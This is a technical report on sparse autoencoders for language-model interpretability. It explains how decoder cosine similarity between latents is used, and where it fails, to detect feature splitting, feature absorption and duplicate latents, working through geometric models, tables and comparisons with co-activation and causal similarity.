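# Detecting Feature Splitting, Feature Absorption and Duplicate Latents in Sparse Autoencoders from Decoder Cosine Similarity

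## How decoder cosine similarity is used to compare latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rebuilds the internal activations of a larger network, usually a language model, from a few learned directions at a time. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute what they do, turned to SAEs because single neurons are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more properties than it has neurons, so each property corresponds to a direction that runs across many neurons. Researchers use SAEs to try to recover those directions.

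In this report, a feature is a property that the model itself represents, and a latent is one learned unit of the SAE, which may or may not capture a feature. Many papers call both "features." The full set of latents is the dictionary, and the number of latents is its width. Researchers often want to know whether two latents capture the same feature, and the quickest check is to measure the angle between their decoder directions.

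### What the encoder and the decoder do

Let $x$ be the model's activation at one position in a text, written as a vector of $n$ numbers, and let the SAE have $m$ latents. The encoder computes one activation per latent, and the decoder turns those activations back into an approximation of $x$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec} = b_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

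The function $\sigma$ keeps the activations non-negative and leaves most of them at zero. Latent $i$ "fires" on an input $x$ when $f_i(x)$ is above zero. It then adds $f_i(x)\,d_i$ to the reconstruction, where $d_i$ is its decoder direction, the $i$-th column of $W_{dec}$. Some versions subtract a bias from $x$ first, which doesn't affect what follows.

Training minimises the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2$. Since $m$ is usually much larger than $n$, many different combinations of latents could rebuild the same activation, and minimising error alone does not favour a readable one. SAE training therefore also encourages sparsity. The older method adds an L1 penalty, $\lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$, to the loss, where $\lambda$ sets its strength. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) instead uses TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest activations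 on each input, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. This fixes in advance the number of active latents, whose average is known as L0. With either method, an SAE does better if it can describe an input with fewer latents, and this pressure causes some of the faults described below.

A latent's encoder determines when it fires, and its decoder determines the direction it adds to the reconstruction. These two vectors can point in different directions. In a replication published alongside *Towards Monosemanticity*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder. Nanda attributes this to their different roles, since the encoder has to detect a feature while avoiding interference from similar ones, whereas the decoder only has to approximate the feature's direction.

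### Measuring the angle

Decoder cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two decoder directions:

$$\cos(d_i, d_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert d_j\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two directions coincide, 0 when they are perpendicular and -1 when they are opposite. For example, the two-dimensional decoder vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 12 + 12 = 24 and each has length 5, so their cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees. The vectors (3, 4) and (-4, 3) have a dot product of zero and therefore a cosine of zero. Doubling (4, 3) to (8, 6) doubles its dot product with (3, 4) but leaves the cosine at 0.96. Real activation spaces have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and random directions in them are almost perpendicular, as *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) points out.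 A cosine of 0.96 between two latents of a real SAE is therefore very unlikely to arise by chance.

Most SAE training code also holds each decoder direction at length 1. The reconstruction depends only on the product $f_i(x)\,d_i$, so without this constraint an SAE could double every $d_i$ and halve every $f_i(x)$, which would halve the L1 penalty without changing the output or making the activations sparser. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, credit Bricken and colleagues with preventing this by fixing the lengths. If an SAE was trained without the constraint, a researcher can impose it afterwards by dividing each decoder column by its length and multiplying that latent's activations by the same number. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, do this before comparing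 latents. Once all directions have unit length, their cosine similarity is their dot product, which is 0.96 for (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6).

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives two reasons to compare decoders rather than encoders. First, encoder directions have to pick out the small regions where latents fire, which pulls them away from the direction that carries the meaning. Second, training already discourages identical encoders. Two latents with the same encoder would fire on the same inputs by the same amount, so the SAE could merge them into one latent with decoder $d_i + d_j$ and reduce the sparsity penalty. The loss has no comparable penalty for two latents with similar decoders that fire at different times, so that kind of redundancy can survive training.

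The second argument is weaker than it looks. Under an L1 penalty with unit-length decoders, the merged latent needs an activation $\lVert d_i + d_j\rVert$ times as large. For identical decoders that factor is 2, so merging does not reduce the penalty. Nanda's replication also contains a counterexample. More than half of the latents in that SAE fired on fewer than one input in 10,000, and almost all of these shared a single encoder direction but had different decoders, so comparing decoders would not have grouped them.

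### Three faults

Feature splitting occurs when several more specific latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent of a smaller dictionary. The standard example is base64, a scheme that writes arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of several widths on the same model. In the SAE with 512 latents, one latent fired on all base64 text. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three base64 latents, one firing mainly on letters, one mainly on digits, and one on strings that decode to ASCII, the ordinary characters of English text. The SAE with 16,384 latents had many more.

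The model uses some of these distinctions to predict the next token. Its tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a digit token is less likely to be followed by another, and the digit latent gives digits less support as the next token. Splitting can also be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a "starts with L" latent split into one for capital "L" and one for lower-case "l", and did not consider this a problem because both are easy to identify. Splitting does cause a problem if someone finds the letters latent, labels it "base64" and uses it as a detector, because it will miss the digits. Someone who counts latents to count features will also get one, three or many for base64, depending on the width of the SAE.

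Feature absorption requires a hierarchy in which a child feature is present only when its parent is. For example, "this is the word *short*" implies "this word starts with S". Ideally, an SAE would have a latent for each feature, and both would fire on "short". Chanin and colleagues describe how the SAE can instead add the "starts with S" direction to the decoder of the "short" latent and stop firing the "starts with S" latent on that word. The reconstruction is just as good, with one active latent instead of two.

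Chanin and colleagues found a case of absorption in an SAE for Google's Gemma 2 2B model. One latent seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines the share of true cases that a classifier catches with the share of its positive calls that are right). It did not fire on "short", but a latent specific to that word did. Absorption is easy to miss because every strong example of the general latent firing does start with S, and the gaps show up only when someone checks the words on which it did not fire. The researchers worry most about latents used to monitor for bias or deceptive behaviour, where people would take a latent's failure to fire as reassurance. Absorption also distorts counts, because counting all the S-words requires the general latent and every specific latent that fires in its place.

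Duplicate latents represent the same feature, either within one dictionary or across dictionaries trained from different seeds (the seed sets an SAE's random starting weights). Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of the small language model Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order but different seeds. Each SAE learned a latent for the percent sign, and the two latents had a similarity of 0.75. An automated pipeline described one as marking proportions or rates and the other as a symbol that follows a number and denotes a proportion. Such duplicates are not a defect in separate dictionaries, but within one dictionary they would make a count of latents overstate the number of features. Each latent might also miss percent signs that the other handles, and a researcher who switched one off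 to see how the model behaves without the feature could leave the other active.

### The test, step by step

The reason for comparing angles comes from *Towards Monosemanticity*, which plotted the decoder directions of three dictionaries together and found that the base64 latents formed a tight cluster, as did those for Arabic script. Bricken and colleagues suggested that related features tend to have similar effects on the model's predictions and so need similar directions. The cosine similarity test assumes the converse, that latents with a small angle between them share a feature. The observation alone doesn't establish this. How far it holds has to be tested empirically, and also depends on the angle one should expect from splitting, absorption or duplication.

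The procedure itself is short.

1. Divide every decoder column by its length.
2. Compute the cosine of every pair of latents. With unit-length columns, one matrix product $D_A^{\top} D_B$ gives them all. To search a single dictionary, multiply it by itself and ignore each latent's cosine of 1 with its own direction. Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents yield about a billion cosines.
3. For each latent, find its nearest neighbour, the latent with which it has the highest cosine. That value is its maximum cosine similarity, $\max_j \cos(d_i, d_j)$.
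4. Flag the pair if the value passes a threshold. Many papers use 0.7, though the choice is a convention and varies between models.
5. Inspect the flagged pairs: read the texts on which each latent fires most strongly and the next tokens that each one makes more likely.

Neuronpedia, a public website with a page for each latent of many SAEs, has a "Top Features by Cosine Similarity" panel. A reader who looks up a base64 latent in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, can use it to find the most similar latents.

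Papers differ over the third step. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lets several latents in one dictionary share the same nearest neighbour in another. Paulo and Belrose prefer a one-to-one pairing, which they compute with the Hungarian algorithm to get the highest average similarity. They report that the two approaches give nearly the same result for comparisons between seeds. The choice matters for splitting, though, because the general base64 latent can have only one partner in a one-to-one pairing, and the remaining fragments must pair with other latents or stay unpaired.

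Researchers also condense the comparison into one number. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses the mean maximum cosine similarity, which averages each latent's highest cosine similarity over all latents. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, average the absolute cosine over the best one-to-one pairing of latents. Their score ignores the length and sign of the directions, so exactly opposite directions count as a perfect match.

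The great attraction of the test is that it needs only the SAE's weights. The main alternative, co-activation similarity, measures how far two latents fire together:

$$\rho(i,j) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_i f_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_i^2]\,\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]}}$$

Estimating the averages $\mathbb{E}$ requires choosing a body of text and running the model on it, and a stable estimate for a latent that fires once in a million tokens takes a lot of text. Leask and colleagues chose decoder cosine partly because it takes less computation and partly because it reflects what a latent does to the reconstruction. They also checked it against activations in two GPT-2 SAEs, with 768 and 1,536 latents. Among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, decoder cosine and the activation-based measure shared 87 per cent of their variance.

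That agreement may not hold for other SAEs. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that one measure can be 1 while the other is 0, even when the reconstruction is perfect. Two latents that write the same direction but never fire on the same input have a decoder cosine of 1 and a co-activation of 0. Two latents that always fire together, in fixed proportion, but write perpendicular directions have a decoder cosine of 0 and a co-activation of 1.

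### What a match means within and between dictionaries

High cosine similarity between two latents in the same dictionary suggests that one is redundant. Zhang and Wang include non-redundancy, meaning one latent per concept, among five requirements for a dictionary that people can use to explain a model. If many latents cluster around a few directions, the SAE represents fewer distinct concepts than its width implies. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* raises a related concern about using an SAE's width to measure progress, which is that many latents might tile a single feature that varies along several dimensions.

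A match between seeds is a good sign because it suggests that a finding does not depend on the random start. Song and colleagues give practical reasons to want such matches: other groups can replicate an explanation or a circuit only if the same latents recur, labels worked out for one SAE can be reused for the next, and recurrence lends some credibility to latents from private data that outsiders cannot inspect. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) goes further and treats recurrence between seeds as a condition for calling a feature "real". (Transcoders are relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input.) Bricken and colleagues were more cautious, saying recurrence shows that features are not mere artefacts of the training method, or at least that any artefacts arise consistently. The second possibility is serious because every seed faces the same sparsity pressure,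 so a distortion caused by that pressure could well appear in every run. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also treats consistency across seeds as desirable but ranks faithfulness to the model's mechanism above it.

Some studies use cosine similarity to measure both reproducibility and redundancy. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) applies a cosine threshold to count how often a latent reappears across seeds. It then pools the latents of several SAEs, discards near-copies using the same threshold, and starts new SAEs from the rest. A high score on one measure is little evidence of the other. For example, if one dictionary contains two copies of a percent-sign latent and another contains one, nearest-neighbour matching pairs both copies with that one latent and counts two reproducible latents, without showing that one of them is redundant.

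## Theory: the decoder angles each fault should produce

To interpret a cosine of 0.7 between two latents' decoder vectors, a researcher needs to know what cosine to expect from chance, duplication, splitting and absorption. Simple geometric models give an expected cosine for each case, but different faults can produce the same one.

### Chance and crowding

Suppose first that the decoder directions were random, each drawn uniformly from all directions in $n$ dimensions. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the exact probability density of the cosine $\rho$ between any two of them:

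$$g(\rho) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,\frac{\Gamma(n/2)}{\Gamma((n-1)/2)}\,(1-\rho^2)^{(n-3)/2}$$

The cosine between two random directions in $n$ dimensions has mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{n}$. If we choose axes so that one direction is the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the other direction. The squares of that direction's $n$ coordinates sum to 1, so by symmetry each square averages $1/n$. The standard deviation is 0.036 in GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, and 0.021 in Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304.

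A nearest-neighbour search picks out the most similar pairs from the 134 million in a dictionary of 16,384 latents. Cai and colleagues also derive the distribution of the largest cosine among many random directions. For 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the median largest cosine is about 0.12. A typical direction has a cosine of about 0.08 with its nearest neighbour, and the probability that any pair reaches 0.7 is below $10^{-300}$.

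Random directions are more likely to have high cosines in spaces with fewer dimensions. Cai and colleagues calculate that cosines as high as 0.615 can arise by chance among 50 random directions in 30 dimensions, so a toy model with few dimensions needs its own baseline. A real SAE also needs its own baseline if its decoder directions are concentrated in a small part of the space. If they all lay within a 100-dimensional subspace of the 2,304-dimensional space, random cosines would have a standard deviation of 0.1.

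Crowding is a separate worry. A dictionary with more latents than dimensions cannot keep all its directions perpendicular, so some similarity is unavoidable. The Welch bound, which *Frame Coherence and Sparse Signal Processing* (2011) gives for $m$ unit vectors in $n$ dimensions, sets a minimum for the largest absolute cosine:

$$\max_{i\neq j}|\cos(d_i,d_j)| \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{m-n}{n(m-1)}}$$

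With $m = 16{,}384$ and $n = 2{,}304$, the right-hand side is 0.019. Widening the dictionary hardly changes this, because the bound approaches $1/\sqrt{n}$, here 0.021, when vectors far outnumber dimensions (*A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, 2026). The bound is only a lower limit, and even the best possible arrangement may have a larger maximum cosine. But random directions have a largest cosine of about 0.12, so lack of space cannot force the maximum for a dictionary of this size much above that. A cosine of 0.7 must therefore come from the data or from training.

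The average cosine over all pairs is a poor test for redundancy. Suvorikova and colleagues point out that the Welch expression, before taking the square root, is also a lower bound on the mean squared cosine, and that a dictionary reaches this bound exactly when its directions cover the space evenly. A dictionary can do this with any number of copies. For example, seven copies of a set of 2,304 perpendicular directions give 16,128 directions that reach the minimum, yet every latent has six exact duplicates, which a nearest-neighbour search would find immediately.

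### Duplicates

Two latents that both capture a feature without error have the same decoder direction, so their cosine is 1. Whether training discourages such duplicates depends on how it enforces sparsity. Under an L1 penalty, as noted earlier, merging them does not reduce the penalty. If they supply shares $t$ and $1-t$ of a feature of strength $z$, their total penalty is $tz + (1-t)z = z$, however they split the feature. Under TopK, duplicates that fire together occupy two of the $k$ active slots, and the SAE loses whatever another latent could have contributed in the second. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term rank interference for this kind of competition, in which a latent that would otherwise fire stays off because others have higher scores. TopK therefore discourages duplicates that fire together,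 but not duplicates that fire on different inputs, since these occupy only one slot at a time.

The L1 penalty favours merging imperfect copies, but only weakly. If two latents with cosine $s$ both fire at strength $a$, their activations sum to $2a$ and their combined contribution has length $a\sqrt{2+2s}$. A single latent pointing midway between them could make the same contribution with an activation of $a\sqrt{2+2s}$. At $s = 0.9$, this is 2.5 per cent less than $2a$.

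A single underlying quantity can also produce two latents whose decoder directions have a cosine of -1. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, discusses an earlier finding that the latents of Gemma 2 SAEs that fire on 10 to 50 per cent of inputs form pairs with opposite decoder directions. Activations cannot go below zero, so a single latent cannot represent movement both up and down from a baseline. Dorrell proves that an optimal SAE needs at most two latents for data that vary along one dimension. In the limit of a weak penalty, it uses one latent if the quantity is at its minimum more than half the time, and otherwise uses two that point in opposite directions. The pairs disappear in SAEs that allow negative activations. A search for high cosines would miss these pairs unless it used absolute values.

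### Splitting

Splitting should produce a range of angles, depending on how much the new latents differ. Suppose a small dictionary has a parent latent with unit direction $p$, and a larger one replaces it with several children. Each child writes the parent direction plus a part of its own. The base64 digits latent, for example, might write "base64" plus "digit". Let $u_i$ be the unit direction of child $i$'s own part, perpendicular to $p$, and let $r$ be the size of that part relative to the parent part:

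$$d_i = \frac{p + r\,u_i}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}$$

Since $p \cdot u_i = 0$, the two cosines follow directly:

$$\cos(p, d_i) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}, \qquad \cos(d_i, d_j) = \frac{1 + r^2\,(u_i\cdot u_j)}{1+r^2}$$

If the children's own parts are also perpendicular to each other, the sibling cosine simplifies to $1/(1+r^2)$, the square of the parent-child cosine.

Both assumptions have some support, but the first has more. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) cites work in which language models encode semantic hierarchy as orthogonality, which fits a child made of its parent plus a perpendicular part. It also cites work in which categories end up at the vertices of a simplex, a shape with equally distant corners, such as an equilateral triangle or a regular tetrahedron. In that arrangement, siblings' own parts point away from each other, with $u_i \cdot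 u_j = -1/(K-1)$ for $K$ children. This value is close to zero when $K$ is large but is -1 when $K = 2$.

Two opposite children are a realistic case. If both are equally common and equally strong, a single latent in the small dictionary reconstructs them best by pointing halfway between them, so their own parts are exact opposites. The table gives the cosines for three values of $r$.

| Size of own part, $r$ | Parent and child | Siblings, own parts perpendicular | Two siblings, own parts opposite |
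|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.20 | -0.60 |

A threshold of 0.7 therefore matches a parent and child up to $r = 1.02$, but it matches two siblings only up to $r = 0.65$ if their own parts are perpendicular, and up to $r = 0.42$ if they are opposite. When the own parts are perpendicular and $r$ is between 0.65 and 1.02, the parent in the small dictionary matches every child in the large one, but the children do not match each other, so a search of the large dictionary alone will miss the split.

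At the other extreme, $r = 0$, the children all keep the parent's direction, and each fires only on its own portion of the inputs. Suvorikova and colleagues use this case as their idealised model of splitting. Every decoder cosine is 1, so the angles alone can't distinguish the children from duplicates. Siblings have a co-activation of 0. A child that accounts for a fraction $q$ of the parent's energy (its mean squared activation) has a co-activation of $\sqrt{q}$ with the parent, which is 0.58 for each of three equal children.

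Duplicates can have the same cosine as siblings. Suppose two seeds learn the same feature, but each latent has an error of relative size $r$ in a direction perpendicular to the feature and to the other latent's error. Their cosine is again $1/(1+r^2)$. The two percent-sign latents that Paulo and Belrose found at 0.75 would fit this model with $r = 0.58$, each lying 30 degrees from a shared true direction. They would fit equally well as two siblings of some broader feature. The cosine alone can't distinguish these cases, so the descriptions of when the latents fire matter.

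According to Dorrell, splitting has no natural stopping point. If two latents fire on an input, a third pointing along their sum can reconstruct the input with less total activation. With unlimited latents, the optimum gives every distinct direction in the data, measured from the decoder bias, its own latent. The exception is data so close to the bias that encoding them would increase the penalty more than it reduces the reconstruction error. If the data contain directions very close together, a wide enough dictionary could therefore have siblings with cosines arbitrarily near 1.

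### Absorption

For absorption, the angle depends on the relative strength of two features. Suvorikova and colleagues model a general feature with direction $d_{gen}$ and a specific one with direction $d_{sp}$, both of unit length and perpendicular to each other. In the example from Chanin and colleagues, these would be "starts with S" and "short". Whenever the specific feature is present, so is the general one, at $c$ times its strength. If the specific feature has strength $h$, the activation contains

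$$h\,d_{sp} + c\,h\,d_{gen} = \sqrt{1+c^2}\;h\;d_{abs}, \qquad d_{abs} = \frac{d_{sp} + c\,d_{gen}}{\sqrt{1+c^2}}$$

An SAE with two separate latents writes the two terms on the left. An SAE with absorption writes the single term on the right and leaves the general latent off. The absorbing latent's cosines with the two original directions are

$$\cos(d_{abs}, d_{gen}) = \frac{c}{\sqrt{1+c^2}}, \qquad \cos(d_{abs}, d_{sp}) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+c^2}}$$

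The cosine with the general latent reaches 0.7 only if $c$ is at least $0.7/\sqrt{1-0.49}$, or about 0.98, which means the general feature has to be about as strong as the specific one. If the model represents the identity of the word "short" twice as strongly as its first letter, $c$ is 0.5 and the cosine is 0.45. That is well below the usual threshold, but still more than 20 standard deviations above chance in Gemma 2 2B.

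Comparison with a second dictionary that keeps the features separate may not reveal absorption. The squares of the two cosines above sum to 1, so the absorbing latent always has a cosine of at least 0.707 with one of the two separate latents. When $c$ is below 1, the closer match is the latent for "short". A researcher would conclude that both dictionaries contain a latent for "short" and would not notice that one latent's decoder direction also includes "starts with S".

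Training favours absorption even when the decoder cosine is too low to reveal it. The L1 penalty is $(1+c)h$ for separate latents and $\sqrt{1+c^2}\,h$ for an absorbing latent. Absorption therefore reduces the penalty by 29 per cent at $c = 1$, 25 per cent at $c = 0.5$ and 9 per cent at $c = 0.1$, where the absorbing latent's cosine with the general latent is 0.1. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that absorption reduces the penalty for every $c$ above zero. Under TopK, absorption frees a whole slot regardless of $c$.

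Absorption can also be partial. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, describe splitting and absorption with one model in which the specific latent takes over a share $\alpha$ of the general latent's activation. If the general and specific features have strengths $z_1$ and $z_2$, the L1 cost is

$$(1-\alpha)\,z_1 + \sqrt{(\alpha z_1)^2 + z_2^2}$$

With both strengths equal to 1, the sparsity penalty falls from 2 with no absorption to 1.62 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 1.41 at $\alpha = 1$. For these activations, the specific latent's direction is proportional to $d_{sp} + \alpha c\,d_{gen}$, with $c = z_1/z_2$. (The paper's printed formula for this direction swaps the two weights.) The specific latent's cosine with the general latent is $\alpha c/\sqrt{1+\alpha^2c^2}$, so at $c = 1$ half-absorption gives 0.45, compared with 0.71 for full absorption.

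Jin and colleagues conclude that L1 and TopK both favour absorption, but their proof for TopK compares only no absorption with complete absorption. A half-absorbed general feature still needs two active latents, so in this model absorption has no benefit under TopK until it is complete, whereas each step towards it lowers the L1 penalty. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty might therefore show more partial absorption, and lower cosines, than TopK SAEs.

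### Which angles a trained dictionary can keep

These models compare a few arrangements chosen in advance. Dorrell asks a more general question: which combinations of angle and firing pattern can survive training at all? The analysis concerns the L1 objective with unit-length decoders, and it assumes that the SAE can choose the best activations for each input without the limits of a real encoder. If such a dictionary is at an optimum, no small change to it can lower the loss. For two latents $j$ and $k$, this gives a simple requirement. Let $\mu_k$ be the average activation of latent $k$. Then

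$$-\cos(d_j, d_k) \;\text{ must lie within the range of }\; \frac{f_k(x)}{\mu_k} - 1 \;\text{ over inputs where latent } j \text{ is off}$$

If latent $j$ is "dog" and latent $k$ is "labrador", then $k$ is off whenever $j$ is off, because every labrador is a dog. The range shrinks to the single value -1, and the requirement becomes $\cos(d_j, d_k) = 1$. A general latent and a specific latent that both fire correctly can therefore coexist only if they have the same direction, in which case they would not be separate features. At any other angle, including 90 degrees, some small adjustment lowers the loss.

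Splitting and absorption both solve this problem by making the latents mutually exclusive. If the dog latent stops firing on labradors, the labrador latent can take any of its values while the dog latent is off. If the labrador latent also fires on at most half of all inputs, its largest activation is at least twice its average, so the requirement allows any cosine from -1 to 1. The objective strongly constrains when the latents fire, but their angle depends on the directions in the data.

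The same freedom applies to independent sparse features. If a model represents two of them at a cosine of 0.9, an optimal SAE can learn both correctly at that angle, and the cosine test will wrongly flag the pair. A low cosine doesn't rule out a fault either, because a dictionary with widespread absorption can satisfy the requirement at any angle.

Dorrell checked the pairwise requirement on an SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using 3,700 sufficiently active latents (about 14 million ordered pairs). No pair violated the requirement on the kind of web text used for training. Some pairs violated it on French and German Wikipedia and on code, and these violations tended to be hierarchical. On French Wikipedia, for example, a latent for French loan words fired on every input where a grammatical latent for "as" or "like" fired. The decoder angle of that pair is the same for every text, so it cannot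 be used to detect the change in the relation between the latents. Dorrell notes that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so an SAE can pass the check without being optimal.

### Telling splitting from absorption

Setting $c = 1/r$ turns the absorption formula into the splitting formula:

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+c^2}} = \frac{1/r}{\sqrt{1+1/r^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}$$

Splitting and absorption give cosines of the same form because, in both, a latent writes a general direction plus a perpendicular addition. A cosine of 0.71 could come from a parent and a child with $r = 1$ or from a general latent and an absorbing latent with $c = 1$. The angle cannot distinguish the two cases, but co-activation often can, as the following table shows. Here $q$ is the child's share of the parent's energy, and $\varphi$ is the share of the general feature's energy that falls on inputs where the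 specific feature is present.

| Pair of latents | Decoder cosine | Co-activation |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates that share each activation in fixed proportion | 1 | 1 |
| Duplicates that take turns | 1 | 0 |
| Parent in a small dictionary, child in a large one | $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$ | $\sqrt{q}$ |
| Siblings in one dictionary, own parts perpendicular | $1/(1+r^2)$ | 0 |
| General and specific latents, no absorption | 0 | $\sqrt{\varphi}$ |
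| General and absorbing latents, full absorption | $c/\sqrt{1+c^2}$ | 0 |

The parent in a small dictionary fires wherever its child in the large dictionary fires, but a general latent never fires alongside a latent that has fully absorbed it. Absorption also raises the decoder cosine from zero while reducing co-activation to zero, so a researcher who checks only whether latents fire together might conclude that they are cleanly separated.

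Siblings and absorption are harder to tell apart within one dictionary, because both give a co-activation of zero. Dorrell describes absorption as splitting in which one of the new categories is "none of the others". They differ in which inputs each latent covers. After an ordinary split, each sibling has a coherent subject, such as digits or letters in base64, whereas absorption leaves scattered exceptions in the general latent's subject, such as "short".

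A reference dictionary that represents both features separately makes this easier. In the model of Suvorikova and colleagues, the reference latent for the general feature has a co-activation of $\sqrt{1-\varphi}$ with what remains of the general latent and $\sqrt{\varphi}$ with the absorbing latent. If 36 per cent of the general feature's energy is absorbed ($\varphi = 0.36$), these values are 0.8 and 0.6. The reference latent for the specific feature has a co-activation of 1 with the absorbing latent, although their decoder cosine is only $1/\sqrt{1+c^2}$. The calculation assumes that the two features have a fixed ratio of strengths whenever they co-occur, which will be only approximately true of real features.

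### When angle and behaviour disagree

The models so far derive the decoder angle from an assumed fault. Suvorikova and colleagues use small constructions to show precisely how the reverse inference, from angle to behaviour, fails. The earlier result that decoder cosine and co-activation can disagree completely comes from the first two constructions.

In the first case, the model's activation is always $z\,g$, where $g$ is a fixed direction and $z$ is its strength. One latent handles the inputs where $z$ is at most 2, and the other handles the rest. Both have decoder direction $g$ (cosine 1) but never fire together (co-activation 0), and the L1 penalty is the same as for one latent. A standard ReLU encoder could not produce this exact split. As Zhang and colleagues explain, a ReLU latent fires on everything to one side of a flat boundary, so a latent that responds to weak activations in proportion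 to their strength cannot switch off for strong ones in the same direction. A similar split is possible if other features in the activation distinguish the two groups of inputs.

In the second construction, the activation is $z(g_1 + g_2)$ with $g_1$ and $g_2$ perpendicular. One latent writes $g_1$, the other writes $g_2$, and both always fire at strength $z$. This reverses the two values, but an L1 penalty would discourage this arrangement, since a single latent along $g_1 + g_2$ would incur a penalty of $\sqrt{2}\,z$ instead of $2z$. Neither construction shows that trained SAEs often contain such pairs.

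What a researcher often wants to know is whether two latents have the same effect on the model's output. Let $F$ be the function that turns the activation $a(x)$ into the output, for example the scores for each possible next token. Removing latent $j$ changes the output by

$$e_j(x) = F\big(a(x) - f_j(x)\,d_j\big) - F\big(a(x)\big)$$

Suvorikova and colleagues define causal similarity as the cosine between these changes, taken over all inputs:

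$$s_{caus}(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[e_j \cdot e_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert e_j\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert e_k\rVert^2}}$$

The change has a simple form if removing a latent is a small step. A first-order approximation gives $e_j(x) \approx -f_j(x)\,J(x)\,d_j$, where the Jacobian $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. If this matrix is also the same for every input, it comes out of the averages, and the linearised causal similarity splits into two factors:

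$$s^{lin}_{caus}(j,k) = \rho(j,k)\cdot\frac{(J d_j)\cdot(J d_k)}{\lVert J d_j\rVert\,\lVert J d_k\rVert}$$

The first factor is co-activation. The second is the cosine between the directions after $J$ has transformed them, which equals the ordinary decoder cosine for every pair only if $J$ preserves all angles. Latents that never fire together have a linearised causal similarity of zero, even when their decoders are identical. It is therefore a poor test of whether two siblings from a split have the same effect on different inputs. The transformed cosine alone is a better test.

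Both assumptions are strong for a language model. The layers after the SAE are nonlinear, so the Jacobian varies with the input and the two factors no longer separate, although a version of co-activation weighted by the size of each effect still limits how large the similarity can be. Removing a strongly active latent is also not a small step. Suvorikova and colleagues illustrate the problem with $F(z) = z + Kz^3$ at zero, where the first derivative is 1 and the second is 0, but a step of length 1 produces an error of size $K$, which can be arbitrarily large. Bounding the error requires knowing how curved $F$ is along the whole path of the ablation, not only at its start.

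The factorisation does show how two almost parallel latents can have opposite effects. Let $u$ and $v$ be perpendicular unit directions, and let the decoders be

$$d_j = \frac{u + \varepsilon v}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}}, \qquad d_k = \frac{u - \varepsilon v}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}}$$

Their cosine is $(1-\varepsilon^2)/(1+\varepsilon^2)$, or 0.98 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Suppose the later layers respond only to $v$, so that $Ju = 0$. The transformed directions are then exact opposites, and the linearised causal similarity is $-\rho(j,k)$. Removing one latent lowers any output that $v$ raises, and removing the other raises it.

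The effect does not depend on the extreme assumption that $u$ has no influence on the output. If $J$ keeps $u$ and $v$ perpendicular and $v$ has ten times as much influence on the output as $u$, the transformed cosine at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is zero. The pair is also two siblings with opposite own parts and $r = 0.1$, the kind of split that looks most like harmless duplication. The base64 latents suggest why this could matter in practice. The model uses the difference between digits and letters to predict the next token, so a small difference in direction may carry most of what the later layers use.

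The cosine test can also miss redundant latents. If the later layers respond only to the sum of two perpendicular directions, latents that write those directions have identical effects per unit of activation, even though their decoder cosine is 0. Their linearised causal similarity equals their co-activation, so two such latents that always fire together in fixed proportion would be fully redundant in their effect on the output.

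Absorption can reverse the apparent effect of a specific feature. Suvorikova and colleagues give an example with $c = 2$, in which the output rises by 1 for each unit of the general direction and falls by 1 for each unit of the specific direction. The absorbing latent writes two parts of the general direction for each part of the specific one, so its net effect per unit of activation is $(2-1)/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45. It fires on exactly the same inputs as a separate latent for the specific feature would, but removing it lowers the output, whereas removing the separate latent would raise it.

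## Toy models: decoder angles when the true features are known

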